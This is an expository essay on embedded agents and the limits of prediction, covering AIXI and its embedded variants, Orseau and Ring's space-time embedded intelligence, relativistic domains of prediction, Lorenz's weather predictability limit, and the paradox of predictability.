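# Situatedness and local prediction in embedded agents

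## Agents outside and inside the world they predict

An embedded agent is part of the world it predicts and acts on. People, animals and robots are embedded, and so is a computer program, because it runs on hardware that has a location and uses power. Much of the theory of rational choice and machine learning instead describes dualistic agents, which are outside their environment and interact with it only through defined inputs and outputs. Research on embedded agents examines how much of that theory still holds when the agent is part of its environment. Philosophers of physics, control theorists and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this question.

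The standard picture of a predictor with no such limits comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in his *Essay on probabilities* of 1814. He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and can analyse all of this information. It would be as certain of the future as of the past. This picture assumes determinism, the thesis that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Laplace thought astronomy offered a feeble human version of this intelligence. He gave the example of Alexis Clairaut, who calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and predicted its return for about the beginning of April 1759, which Laplace says observation confirmed. Clairaut could treat the comet almost as an outsider would, because his calculations had no noticeable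 effect on its orbit.

Suppose Laplace's intelligence lives in the universe it predicts. It must collect its data from inside that universe. Its calculations are movements of matter, so they are part of the future it is calculating. Its memory is only a portion of the universe but has to hold a description of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* therefore separates determinism from predictability, and cites mathematical work showing that no intelligence embedded in a world like ours, even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict the actual future. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael defines a "natural oracle" as a part of the universe that can predict all future events from knowledge of the past. She argues that determinism does not make a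 natural oracle possible, and in a lecture, *Laplace Meets Gödel* (2024), she extends the claim to every physical theory.

### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use two characters to contrast agents outside and inside the world they predict. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any input. He doesn't need to think about himself, because his brain is not part of the game.

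Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into, and the action she will take is one more fact about the environment. Since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to pick the best of several, which is a problem for the theory of choice. She is smaller than her environment and cannot store a detailed and accurate model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can study and improve her own workings, and other things can damage them.

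Demski and Garrabrant draw four features of an embedded agent from this contrast. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts are similar to the parts of the environment. They warn against treating these as separate problems. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, which would make it unclear which events count as the agent's own output.

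### The agent–environment loop

Alexei's situation has a standard mathematical form in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward (the usual textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. In the simplest version, the Markov decision process, the observation is the complete current state of the environment, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and the action.

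Few real agents see the complete state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds this limitation. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a set of observations $o$, a reward function, and two tables of probabilities: $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $O(o \mid s',a)$, the chance of observing $o$ on arrival there. Because the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every step:

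$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum uses the old belief to compute the probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that made the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A delivery robot in a hospital has just restarted and gives equal probability to being in the east or the west corridor. Its camera reports a fire door 90% of the time in the east corridor and 30% in the west. The robot stays where it is, and the camera reports a fire door. Multiplying each corridor's prior probability by the probability of that report gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the east and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the west, so the probability the robot gives to the east corridor rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

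A POMDP therefore describes an agent that sees only part of its world, without modelling the agent as part of that world. The robot in the example starts with the correct tables. Updating its beliefs takes no time, uses no memory that anything else could need, and does not change the hospital. The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convenience. The course notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* place it at the limit of the agent's absolute control, which may differ from the limit of its knowledge, and allow different boundaries for different purposes. A modeller could count the robot's wheels, battery and even its processor as part of the environment, but whatever updates the beliefs would still be outside it.

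### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, removes the assumption that the agent starts with the correct tables. It is the most complete account available of an ideal agent in Alexei's position. At step $k$ it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

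The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a computer program, and each program is one hypothesis about the environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- The innermost sum covers every program that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would output exactly the listed observations and rewards. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen drop out, and this is how it learns.
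- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ gives more weight to shorter programs. Each additional bit halves the weight.
- The square bracket is the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum weighs up the responses the environment might give, and each maximum assumes that AIXI will choose its best action at that later step. The outermost arg max returns the action to take now.

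For example, suppose that AIXI has one step left and only two programs are consistent with the past, one of 3 bits (weight 1/8) and one of 5 bits (weight 1/32). Pressing the left button earns 1 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one. Pressing the right button earns nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. Multiplying each reward by its program's weight gives left a score of 1/8 and right a score of 3/32, so AIXI presses left. If pressing right earned 5 instead of 3 under the longer program, right would score 5/32 and AIXI would press right.

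AIXI has more computing power than any environment it considers. Each hypothesis is a program that a computer can run, but no computer can run AIXI, because the innermost sum covers infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce the required output. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is too hard to compute to be among the first one's hypotheses. This violates what statisticians call realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

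Researchers have tried to place AIXI inside the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the most direct attempt, an agent they call joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as data that might be explained by the same kinds of programs as its observations. They tested it in the simplest environment they could define, which echoes each action back. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the environment will echo its action. The proof allows an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling its probabilities to add up to one restores learning in every deterministic environment.

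Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which earlier researchers at MIRI built. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Where any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. This gives the agent and its environments the same level of computing power, so each can be a hypothesis for the other. Wyeth and Hutter say the main limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still has unlimited computing time.

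### Position, predictions as events, and finite capacity

Reflective AIXI solves one part of the problem but does not address another, because the word "embedded" covers three facts about an agent. The agent has a position in the world, its predictions are events in that world, and its capacity is finite. These usually occur together, but each would limit an agent even without the other two, as the hospital robot can illustrate.

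Even if the robot had unlimited memory and computing power, and its predictions affected no one, its position would still limit what it could know. For example, it might be on the fourth floor choosing between two lifts when a porter on the ground floor jams a bed in the door of the left-hand one. At that moment, the robot cannot work out that the bed is there unless information it already has reveals the porter's plans. A building network could report the bed within a fraction of a second, but not instantly, because no signal travels faster than light.

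Even with cameras in every room and unlimited computing power, the robot can mispredict its arrival times if it posts them on a screen in each ward. Visitors who read that it will take the left-hand lift at 10:05 use the other one, so the left-hand lift is free early and the robot arrives before the posted time. The robot can allow for this by searching for a time that remains correct after people have read it, but the search fails if a porter decides to hold the lift whenever the posted time is about to be correct. Ismael observes that such effects are very disruptive when predicting what people will do, though negligible when predicting the tides in New Zealand. She expects them for robots as much as for human forecasters.

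Even a robot with every camera feed and no screen has finite capacity. If the hospital has 300 doors, each open or shut, a POMDP belief that gives a separate probability to every combination needs 2³⁰⁰ entries, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The robot has to simplify, perhaps by treating the doors as independent or by ignoring most of them. A complete model of the hospital would also have to include the robot and everything in its memory, so the robot's model of itself alone would be as big as the robot, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* notes. A partial model may be good enough for a particular job. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car of that time, whose model included its distance from a stop sign to the centimetre but nothing about the office building its passenger was about to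 enter.

These facts are worth separating because they have different remedies. More sensors help with position but don't stop the porter from reading the forecast on the screen. Keeping the forecast private does, but then the wards can't use it to find out when the robot will come. A faster processor eases only the limit on capacity.

Being embedded is different from being embodied. Research on embodied cognition studies how an agent's particular body shapes its thinking, for example how the height of a robot's camera or the grip of its wheels changes what it has to work out. Embeddedness requires only that the agent is physically part of its world. A scheduling program on a hospital server has no body in the usual sense, but it is embedded because it shares memory with other programs, stops when the power fails, and changes what people do when they read its output.

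### Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) is the most thorough attempt to write embedding into the definition of a good agent. Orseau and Ring objected that an agent built to AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act, and that an agent may take serious risks if it does not know that something could alter its hardware. Their construction has two steps.

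In the first step, space embedding, the agent's program and memory are inside the environment. At each moment the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. A machine outside the environment, with unlimited computing power, still runs the program. Space embedding alone rules out a universally best learner, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it zero reward, while always giving every other agent the full reward.

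The second step, space-time embedding, removes the outside machine, and the environment now computes the agent as it computes everything else. Separate actions and observations disappear from the mathematics. What remains is a region of the world with contents $\pi_t$ at time $t$, and a value:

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

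Here $\rho$ gives the probability that the world turns the region's past contents $\pi_{<t}$ into $\pi_t$, $u$ scores the resulting history between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each moment counts. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length in bits. No time limit is necessary, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

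Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. The score is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that move across the grid, may enter the square from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting square whose heart survives longest on average. It does not need to represent the score, and once the grid starts running it may drift, spread, or lose any clear boundary with its surroundings.

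This model includes all three facts about embedding. Self-reference causes no difficulty in it, because Orseau and Ring calculate the value of each candidate and select the highest, whether or not that candidate reasons about itself. The main objection to this approach, from MIRI, is that the framework relies on a super-intelligent designer who considers reality from outside and chooses which agent to place in it, which no embedded agent can do. Orseau and Ring partly agree. They write that whoever writes the initial program makes the genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

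The objection does not show that the definition is wrong. The equation can be a reasonable standard for judging an agent even if the agent could never apply it, just as an engineer can judge a thermostat by a standard the thermostat could never apply. But the equation doesn't help an agent already in the world decide what to believe next. That includes the programmers, who would need to know $\rho$ to use it. For us, $\rho$ is the universe we live in, and Orseau and Ring say that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little about the agent.

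## What can be known in advance from one place and time

The Game of Life, the grid of cells from Orseau and Ring's example, is simple enough to show exactly how much an agent can know in advance. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. A cell's next state therefore depends on the 3 by 3 block centred on it. Each cell in that block depends on its own neighbours, so the state two steps ahead depends on a 5 by 5 block, and the state $k$ steps ahead depends on a $(2k+1)$ by $(2k+1)$ block.

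Suppose an agent knows every cell in a 21 by 21 block and nothing about the rest of the grid. After one step it can be certain only of the inner 19 by 19 cells, because the outermost ones have neighbours it can't see. The region it can be certain of loses another ring at each step, leaving 11 by 11 cells after 5 steps, one cell after 10, and none after 11.

The agent can predict slightly more than this from some blocks. For example, a cell on the edge with four live neighbours inside the block will be off at the next step, whatever lies beyond the edge. But the agent cannot rely on getting such a block. If its block is completely empty, a long row of live cells may lie just outside. Under the rules, that row switches on the one next to it, and so on, until the front reaches the middle of the block at step 11. If the grid outside is empty too, the middle cell stays off, but the agent sees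 the same empty block in both cases.

This agent was given its block without having to gather the information. An agent living at the middle cell would have to wait for the information to arrive, and nothing in the Game of Life travels faster than one cell per step. Information from the block's edge takes 10 steps to reach the middle. By then, the only cell the block still determines is the middle cell at step 10, which is the agent's own cell at the present moment. A larger block doesn't help, because information from its edge has further to travel and takes longer to arrive.

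### Light cones and the domain of dependence

In our world, the speed limit is the speed of light. Suppose an observer in the flat (Minkowski) spacetime of special relativity, where gravity is negligible, wants to be certain of what will happen at her own position one minute from now. Light covers about 18 million km in a minute, so anything within that distance could affect her in time. She therefore needs to know the present state of everything in a sphere of that radius, which is about 47 times the distance to the Moon. No signal has yet brought her that information. She sees the edge of the sphere as it was a minute ago, and news of its present state will arrive just as the minute ends.

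Physicists use light cones to show which events can affect an agent at a given place and time, and which events she can affect from there. Her causal past contains the events from which a signal no faster than light could have reached her, and her causal future contains the events that such a signal from her could still reach. All other events are in a region called the absolute elsewhere. They can't affect her now, and she can't affect them, but signals from them can reach her later.

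The physicist Robert Geroch (1977), in *Prediction in General Relativity*, used a standard concept, the domain of dependence, to define what a given region settles. Let $S$ be a region of space at an instant. More exactly, it is a three-dimensional surface in spacetime on which nothing slower than light could travel from one point to another. Its future domain of dependence is

$$D^+(S) = \{\,p : \text{every timelike curve that ends at } p \text{ and has no past endpoint meets } S\,\}$$

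A timelike curve is a possible path of something slower than light, and "no past endpoint" means that the path runs back as far as it can. An event $p$ therefore belongs to $D^+(S)$ if everything that could influence it had to pass through $S$ first. For a region about one light year in size, the domain of dependence extends about one year into the future. It narrows with time, as the certain block does in the Game of Life. If the laws are deterministic, complete data on $S$ fix everything that happens inside the domain.

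Newton's physics has no equivalent, because it sets no limit on speed. Geroch describes two rocket ships that bounce a mass back and forth between them faster and faster, until both ships disappear to infinity in a finite time. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, so objects can rush in from infinity even if they were absent from initial data covering all of space.

### Why determination is not prediction

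Data can determine an event without making it predictable, because someone has to collect the data first. Geroch imagines an observer who sends out assistants to record every part of a region $S$. They return as fast as they can and meet her at a point $q$. She then has enough data to work out what happens at a point $p$ in the domain of dependence of $S$. But $p$ is already in her past, so Geroch calls this a retrodiction.

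To separate the two cases he defined the domain of prediction of a point $q$. Write $I^-(q)$ for the set of events from which something slower than light could have reached $q$. The domain of prediction $P(q)$ contains every event $x$ that meets two conditions:

- every timelike curve that runs back from $x$ without a past endpoint enters $I^-(q)$;
- $I^-(x)$ is not a subset of $I^-(q)$.

Under the first condition, everything that could influence $x$ came through a region the observer at $q$ could have heard from. The second excludes retrodiction by requiring that part of $x$'s past lie outside the observer's past. An event she could already have heard about doesn't meet this condition, because its entire past lies within hers.

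In Minkowski spacetime, $P(q)$ is empty for every $q$, because something the observer at $q$ could not have heard about might always reach the event she is trying to predict. For example, a light ray could arrive from her left at her own position one minute from now. No signal can overtake the ray, so however far back one traces it, no news of it could have reached her yet. Geroch's definition uses objects slower than light, but the argument still works for an object whose speed approaches that of light as one traces it back. It also works for any other event she could not already have heard about, if the object arrives from the side facing away from her.

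This argument requires an unobserved region from which the object could have come. The Einstein universe is a model in which space is finite and has no edge, like a three-dimensional version of the surface of a sphere. Any path traced back far enough there crosses territory from which the observer has already had news. Once she has data from the whole of space at one instant, she can work out her entire future. Geroch stated a theorem that if $P(q)$ contains any event in the future of $q$, the spacetime is a closed universe, meaning that it contains a finite spacelike surface without an edge. The converse does not hold, because in a closed universe that had only just begun, light from the far side would not have had time to reach anyone.

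Predicting one's own future with certainty therefore requires a closed universe, and no observation has shown that ours is closed. The philosopher John Manchak (2008) also proved a theorem of this kind in *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?*, and then asked whether even a closed universe is enough. He objected that Geroch's observer is assumed to know too much, because whether an event is in her domain of prediction depends on the shape of the whole spacetime, and she has information only about her own past.

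Manchak therefore added a condition for what he called genuine prediction. An observer can't tell which spacetime she lives in among all those that contain an exact copy of her causal past. A prediction about $p$ is genuine only if each of these spacetimes also contains a matching copy of the causal past of $p$. The rule covers only inextendible spacetimes, those that are not part of a larger one, because otherwise deleting the predicted event would be enough to defeat a prediction.

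Under this condition, an observer can predict almost nothing. Manchak proved that every genuinely predictable event lies on the boundary of the observer's causal past, so predicting it is almost retrodiction. The proof cuts a thin hole in the observer's spacetime at the predicted event, then joins two copies of the damaged spacetime so that no larger spacetime could repair the hole. An observer in the resulting spacetime has exactly the same past, but the event she predicts does not occur because that point is missing.

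### Ismael's argument from totality

Ismael's argument against natural oracles, the perfect predictors described in the previous section, begins with Newton's physics and doesn't depend on the speed of light. The argument has five steps.

1. A set of past facts fixes a future event only if the laws of nature allow no history that contains those facts and lacks the event.
2. Take any collection of earlier events, even everything that has happened so far. Newton's laws allow another history that contains all of these events and something more, such as an extra planet, whose pull prevents the event in question.
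3. The collection therefore fixes the event only if one adds that these are all the events there were.
4. No collection of local facts establishes this addition. An agent inside the world could go on collecting facts forever without learning that none were missing.
5. An agent inside the world therefore never has information that fixes the future, even if the state of the whole universe does.

The Game of Life shows how far the addition in step 3 can extend prediction. An agent that knows a 21 by 21 block can predict at most 10 steps ahead with certainty. If it also knows that every other cell is off, it can calculate the whole future of the grid. Clairaut lacked this kind of knowledge about the rest of the solar system when he made his prediction of Halley's comet, which Laplace admired. His calculation left out Uranus and Neptune because nobody had discovered them.

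Flat relativistic spacetime changes the second step. There, a complete slice across the past light cone of a future event $e$ fixes $e$ without any addition, because an extra planet beyond the slice would be too far away to affect $e$ in time. But Ismael points out that an observer at any moment before $e$ doesn't have access to part of that slice, which is the same gap that makes Geroch's domain empty. She uses this gap to explain why nobody can give a guaranteed forecast to a counterpredictive device, which does the opposite of whatever prediction it receives.

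A critic would dispute the fourth step. It is correct if "establishes" means "logically implies". But scientists accept many claims about what doesn't exist without logical proof, such as that no large unknown planet orbits closer to the Sun than Mercury. The argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't show how confident an agent may reasonably be that it has left nothing out.

### Whether distant events are already settled

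Ismael also concludes that the distant events needed to fix a future event are "no more or less fixed" than that event itself. In relativistic spacetime, some states of motion place an event in the observer's absolute elsewhere before her present moment and others place it after, so there is no objective order between that event and her here and now. Ismael therefore rejects the view that the missing events have already happened and only the news of them is late.

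Her best support comes from the philosopher Howard Stein. In *On Relativity Theory and Openness of the Future* (1991), Stein asked what it could mean, using only the geometry of Minkowski spacetime, for the state of things at one point to be definite as of another. He proved that, under a few natural conditions, what is definite as of a point must be exactly that point and its causal past. On this definition, events in the absolute elsewhere are not definite for her.

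This depends on the geometry being all there is, but our universe also contains matter. Cosmologists use the average motion of that matter to define a cosmic time, in which the universe is about 13.8 billion years old everywhere. Viglione (2026), in *Not-so-Absolute Cosmic Simultaneity*, notes that in 1936 the physicist James Jeans thought this gave "every justification" for an absolute past, present and future. If Jeans was right, a distant explosion could already have happened in an absolute sense. Viglione also reports a wide range of serious obstacles to this view, so it is disputed at best.

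The word "fixed" raises a second difficulty. Ismael explains it both as lying in one's causal past and as being unalterable from here and now. Events in the absolute elsewhere are fixed only in the second sense, since the observer cannot alter them but they are not in her causal past. *The Block Universe*, an essay on the website Physics Forums, describes them as neither certain nor changeable. Ismael's 2019 article gives them the same status as future events. In her reply to critics, *Author Response to Commentaries* (2024), she says that they fit neither category, which is easier to defend.

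The critics were responding to Ismael's later article, *The Open Universe*. In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2022) accepted that no one at a single place and time can hold enough information to predict the future with certainty, but he found the point redundant because there are so many other reasons why they can't. He also thought it missed what puzzles physicists about determinism, which is that data about a region, even data gathered much later, are compatible with only one future for its domain of dependence. And if the future were open only because data were missing, the problem would return inside a perfectly isolated box or in a suitably closed universe, where an observer's past can determine her future.

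Ismael agrees with the point about later data. She writes that a slice from long before her birth, taken across her past light cone at the end of her life, would fix everything she ever did. She denies only that her actions were therefore "already" determined while she was deciding, because relativity gives that word no suitable meaning. Her reply to Rovelli does not discuss the box, but her reply to two other critics gives part of an answer. There she argues that she could not learn from anything in her past that a slice of it was complete enough to fix the whole future. Even someone who had seen all the way round a closed universe would still have to know that she had seen everything. This defends the claim that the future is unknowable, but not the claim that distant events are unsettled, since in Rovelli's examples those events are in the observer's past.

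The two other critics, the philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), illustrate the limit in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences* with a 1966 story by Larry Niven. In the story, the centre of the galaxy has exploded and a wave of deadly radiation is heading for Earth at the speed of light, so the sky will look normal until the wave arrives. They accept that no observer on Earth could predict this, but doubt that it explains why the future seems open to us. They argue that we have never been able to collect and process even the data within our reach, so this practical obstacle already explains the feeling, and learning that the task is impossible in principle adds nothing.

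The story also tests the stronger claim. Someone near the centre of the galaxy would count the explosion as past and couldn't undo it. There is no objective order between that explosion and the present moment on Earth, so we can't call it past without choosing a frame of reference. It doesn't follow that the explosion might still fail to occur. Ismael's argument is a sound warning about the word "already", but it gives no reason to think that distant events are undecided where they happen.

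### McCoy's reply: prediction by induction

Physicists used general relativity to predict how the Sun bends starlight, and observations confirmed the prediction. Such successes would be hard to explain if prediction were impossible in the theory. The philosopher of physics C. D. McCoy (2015), in *Prediction in general relativity*, argues that Geroch, Manchak and others proved sound theorems but used the wrong concept of prediction. They assume that an observer can use all the data in her causal past and none from outside it, and McCoy thinks both assumptions are mistaken.

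An observer can never collect complete data, even about her own past, because light scatters on its way to her and loses information. There is a more basic problem in Minkowski spacetime, which is flat by definition. Radiation dense enough to carry a complete record of a region would have enough energy to curve spacetime. Real observers fill the gaps in their data by interpolation or statistics.

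McCoy then argues that the second half is too strict. If scientists may infer unobserved events inside their causal past, they may make the same kind of inference about what lies outside it. His example is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which looks almost the same in every direction. We may reasonably expect it to look the same tomorrow and in 1,000 years, although the radiation that will arrive then comes from regions we have not yet seen. Predicting from the laws of nature already relies on induction too, since no observation so far proves that Einstein's equations, for example, will hold next year.

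McCoy replies to Manchak that a real prediction concerns a region of some size, because no instrument can register a single point. Manchak's hole is so thin that everything around it is unchanged, so an observer there would make the same measurable predictions and they would come true. Cutting a wider hole does not work, because one could partly fill it in, which makes the spacetime extendible. McCoy admits that this relies on the rule against extendible spacetimes, which needs its own justification. Without that rule, holes could be arbitrarily large. He then falls back on experience, pointing out that no prediction made with general relativity has ever failed because the predicted event fell into a hole in spacetime.

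McCoy argues that nobody has given a compelling argument for the view, held by some philosophers, that induction supports laws more firmly than claims about how things happen to be arranged. Even if he is right, induction supports some claims about arrangement better than others. An observer can use it to infer that distant regions broadly resemble our own, which is enough to predict the microwave background, but not to find out whether a particular burst of radiation is now 18 million km away. The observer can still say that such bursts are rare and give the chance of one arriving in the next minute.

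In practice, an observer can often predict what will reach her, because most of what matters to her travels much more slowly than light. A tsunami crosses the open ocean at roughly the speed of an airliner, while a radio message about it arrives almost at once. A coastal town can therefore have hours of warning, and a short summary of the distant event is usually enough. By Geroch's standard this is not a prediction, since something faster than the wave might stop it. The town assumes that nothing will, and this assumption has been very reliable.

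The impossibility results hold only as a limit on certainty. In flat spacetime, observation and deduction never guarantee a future event without some assumption about what lies beyond the observer's causal past. McCoy accepts this as an old lesson about human knowledge, but he thinks a different result deserves more attention. Manchak argued in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* (2009) that no observer's data determine the overall structure of the universe, whichever cosmological model is true. McCoy agrees that this problem is unsolved but would not call it a problem about prediction.

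### Imprecise data and the weather

The speed of light hardly limits a weather forecaster, since a signal can reach the far side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second. Her main problem is that her measurements are imprecise, because there are gaps between weather stations and every instrument has some error. This matters because small errors grow in the atmosphere.

Suppose that forecast errors double every two days, and that today's error is 1% of the difference between two weather maps picked at random for the same time of year. After about 13 days, the forecast is no better than a random map. Each halving of the initial error adds only two days, but on this assumption there is in principle no limit to how far ahead one could forecast.

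The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that the atmosphere may be worse than this. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so an error in a small eddy spreads quickly to eddies twice its size, and then more slowly to those twice as large again. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size cuts the time required to about 63%. If the last doubling takes one day, the one before it takes 0.63 days, the one before that 0.40, and so on. The total is

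$$1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + 0.63^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7 \text{ days}$$

Measuring ever smaller eddies extends the forecast by less and less, and the total never exceeds 2.7 days. A forecaster with any error, however small, would face the same limit. In Lorenz's model, the limit was about an hour for motions the size of a single cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. He noted that this result depends on how much of the atmosphere's energy is in its small motions. If the energy falls steeply enough as the motions get smaller, every doubling takes equally long and the fixed limit disappears.

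Meteorologists have usually put the practical limit for a day-by-day forecast at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this figure in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, a forecasting model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather, to make two forecasts for each day of 2020. For each forecast, they adjusted the model's starting state to make the forecast more accurate. Average error at 10 days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

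Vonich and Hakim improved each starting state by comparing the forecast with a record of the weather that followed, working out which changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeating the process. Nobody could have done this on the day of the forecast. So their result is evidence that a better starting state would have allowed a much longer forecast, but it does not show that a forecaster could have found that state in time.

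Even the claim about determination needs some caution. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was 21%, at 4 days. Part of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Such models may also be unsuitable for testing Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started Pangu-Weather from states that differed by very small amounts. Lorenz's limit comes from the fast growth of such small differences, but in Pangu-Weather they did not grow rapidly at first, as they do in physics-based simulations. Relying on the model would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the atmosphere is predictable without limit. With errors as large as those in today's forecasts, Pangu-Weather behaved much more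 like the physics-based simulations.

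## Predicting a world that contains the prediction

A rain forecast has almost no effect on whether it rains, but some forecasts change the events they describe. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will run out of cash, customers may withdraw their savings and make the prediction come true. If a traffic report predicts a jam on the main road, enough drivers may take another route to prevent it.

Philosophers usually study an extreme case, the counterpredictive device from the previous section. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, the box flashes the other one. Such a box is easy to build. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, gets the same behaviour from a program of about ten lines that reads the user's guess of "true" or "false" and prints the opposite.

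### The paradox of predictability

Suppose that a perfect predictor has to tell the box which colour it will flash. The paradox of predictability combines five premises:

1. The universe is deterministic.
2. The predictor has full information. It knows the laws and the complete state of the universe at some earlier time.
3. The predictor has enough computing power to work out any consequence of this information before its deadline.
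4. The predictor reveals its prediction. It enters its honest answer into the box before the box flashes.
5. The box works. It flashes the opposite colour to the one entered.

Suppose a predictor in a deterministic universe has full information and enough computing power to work out which colour a box will flash. It enters that colour, and the box, working as designed, flashes the other one. The prediction is then both right and wrong, so the five premises cannot all be true.

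Dropping any one of the premises removes the contradiction. For example, a person in a deterministic universe can enter a guess into a working box and watch it flash the other colour. So determinism, a revealed prediction and a working box are consistent with each other, and the box gives no reason to doubt determinism. Takács concludes from the paradox that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. That is correct only if the term includes the claim that someone inside the universe could predict everything, which is not part of the first premise.

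The fourth premise needs the word "honest" because a predictor that could lie might decide to enter red, work out that the box would therefore flash green, and so privately make a correct prediction. Similarly, an engineer could program the predictor to enter red whenever it finds no correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, could then know that the box will flash green, but if the predictor entered that prediction, it would become false.

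### Popper, MacKay, Scriven, and Lewis and Richardson

The philosopher Karl Popper started the modern debate in 1950 with *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. Rummens and Cuypers note that he separated determinism, a claim about the world, from predictability, a claim about science. He argued that a machine could not completely predict itself, even under classical physics. One of his arguments used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. According to Popper, a machine could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the machine print an error message whenever it received a mathematical question, and the machine could easily predict that message. Popper's other arguments concern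 limited capacity, since a machine would have difficulty storing a complete description of itself.

In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, considered what happens when you believe a prediction about your own choice. Suppose a scientist with complete knowledge of your brain predicts that you will choose tea. Her calculation describes your brain before you hear the prediction. If you believe it, your brain changes, and her description is out of date. She could instead look for a prediction that would come true if you believed it. MacKay argued that you still wouldn't be mistaken to reject it, because it is only guaranteed to be true if you accept it. He concluded that your choice is "logically indeterminate" for you until you make it, even if your brain is a machine.

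MacKay hoped to show that free will is compatible with determinism. Rummens and Cuypers doubt that unpredictability is so directly connected with freedom. A machine can defy predictions as well as a person can without being free. And someone who helps a neighbour mend a shed, as everybody expected, may still be acting freely.

Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes a person who defies a prediction without being told it. He has the same information and computing power as the predictor, so he works out what the predictor will say and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that this person is unpredictable in principle. A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson pointed out that the argument would also apply to "a suitable robot", and objected that it assumes both sides have time to finish their calculations.

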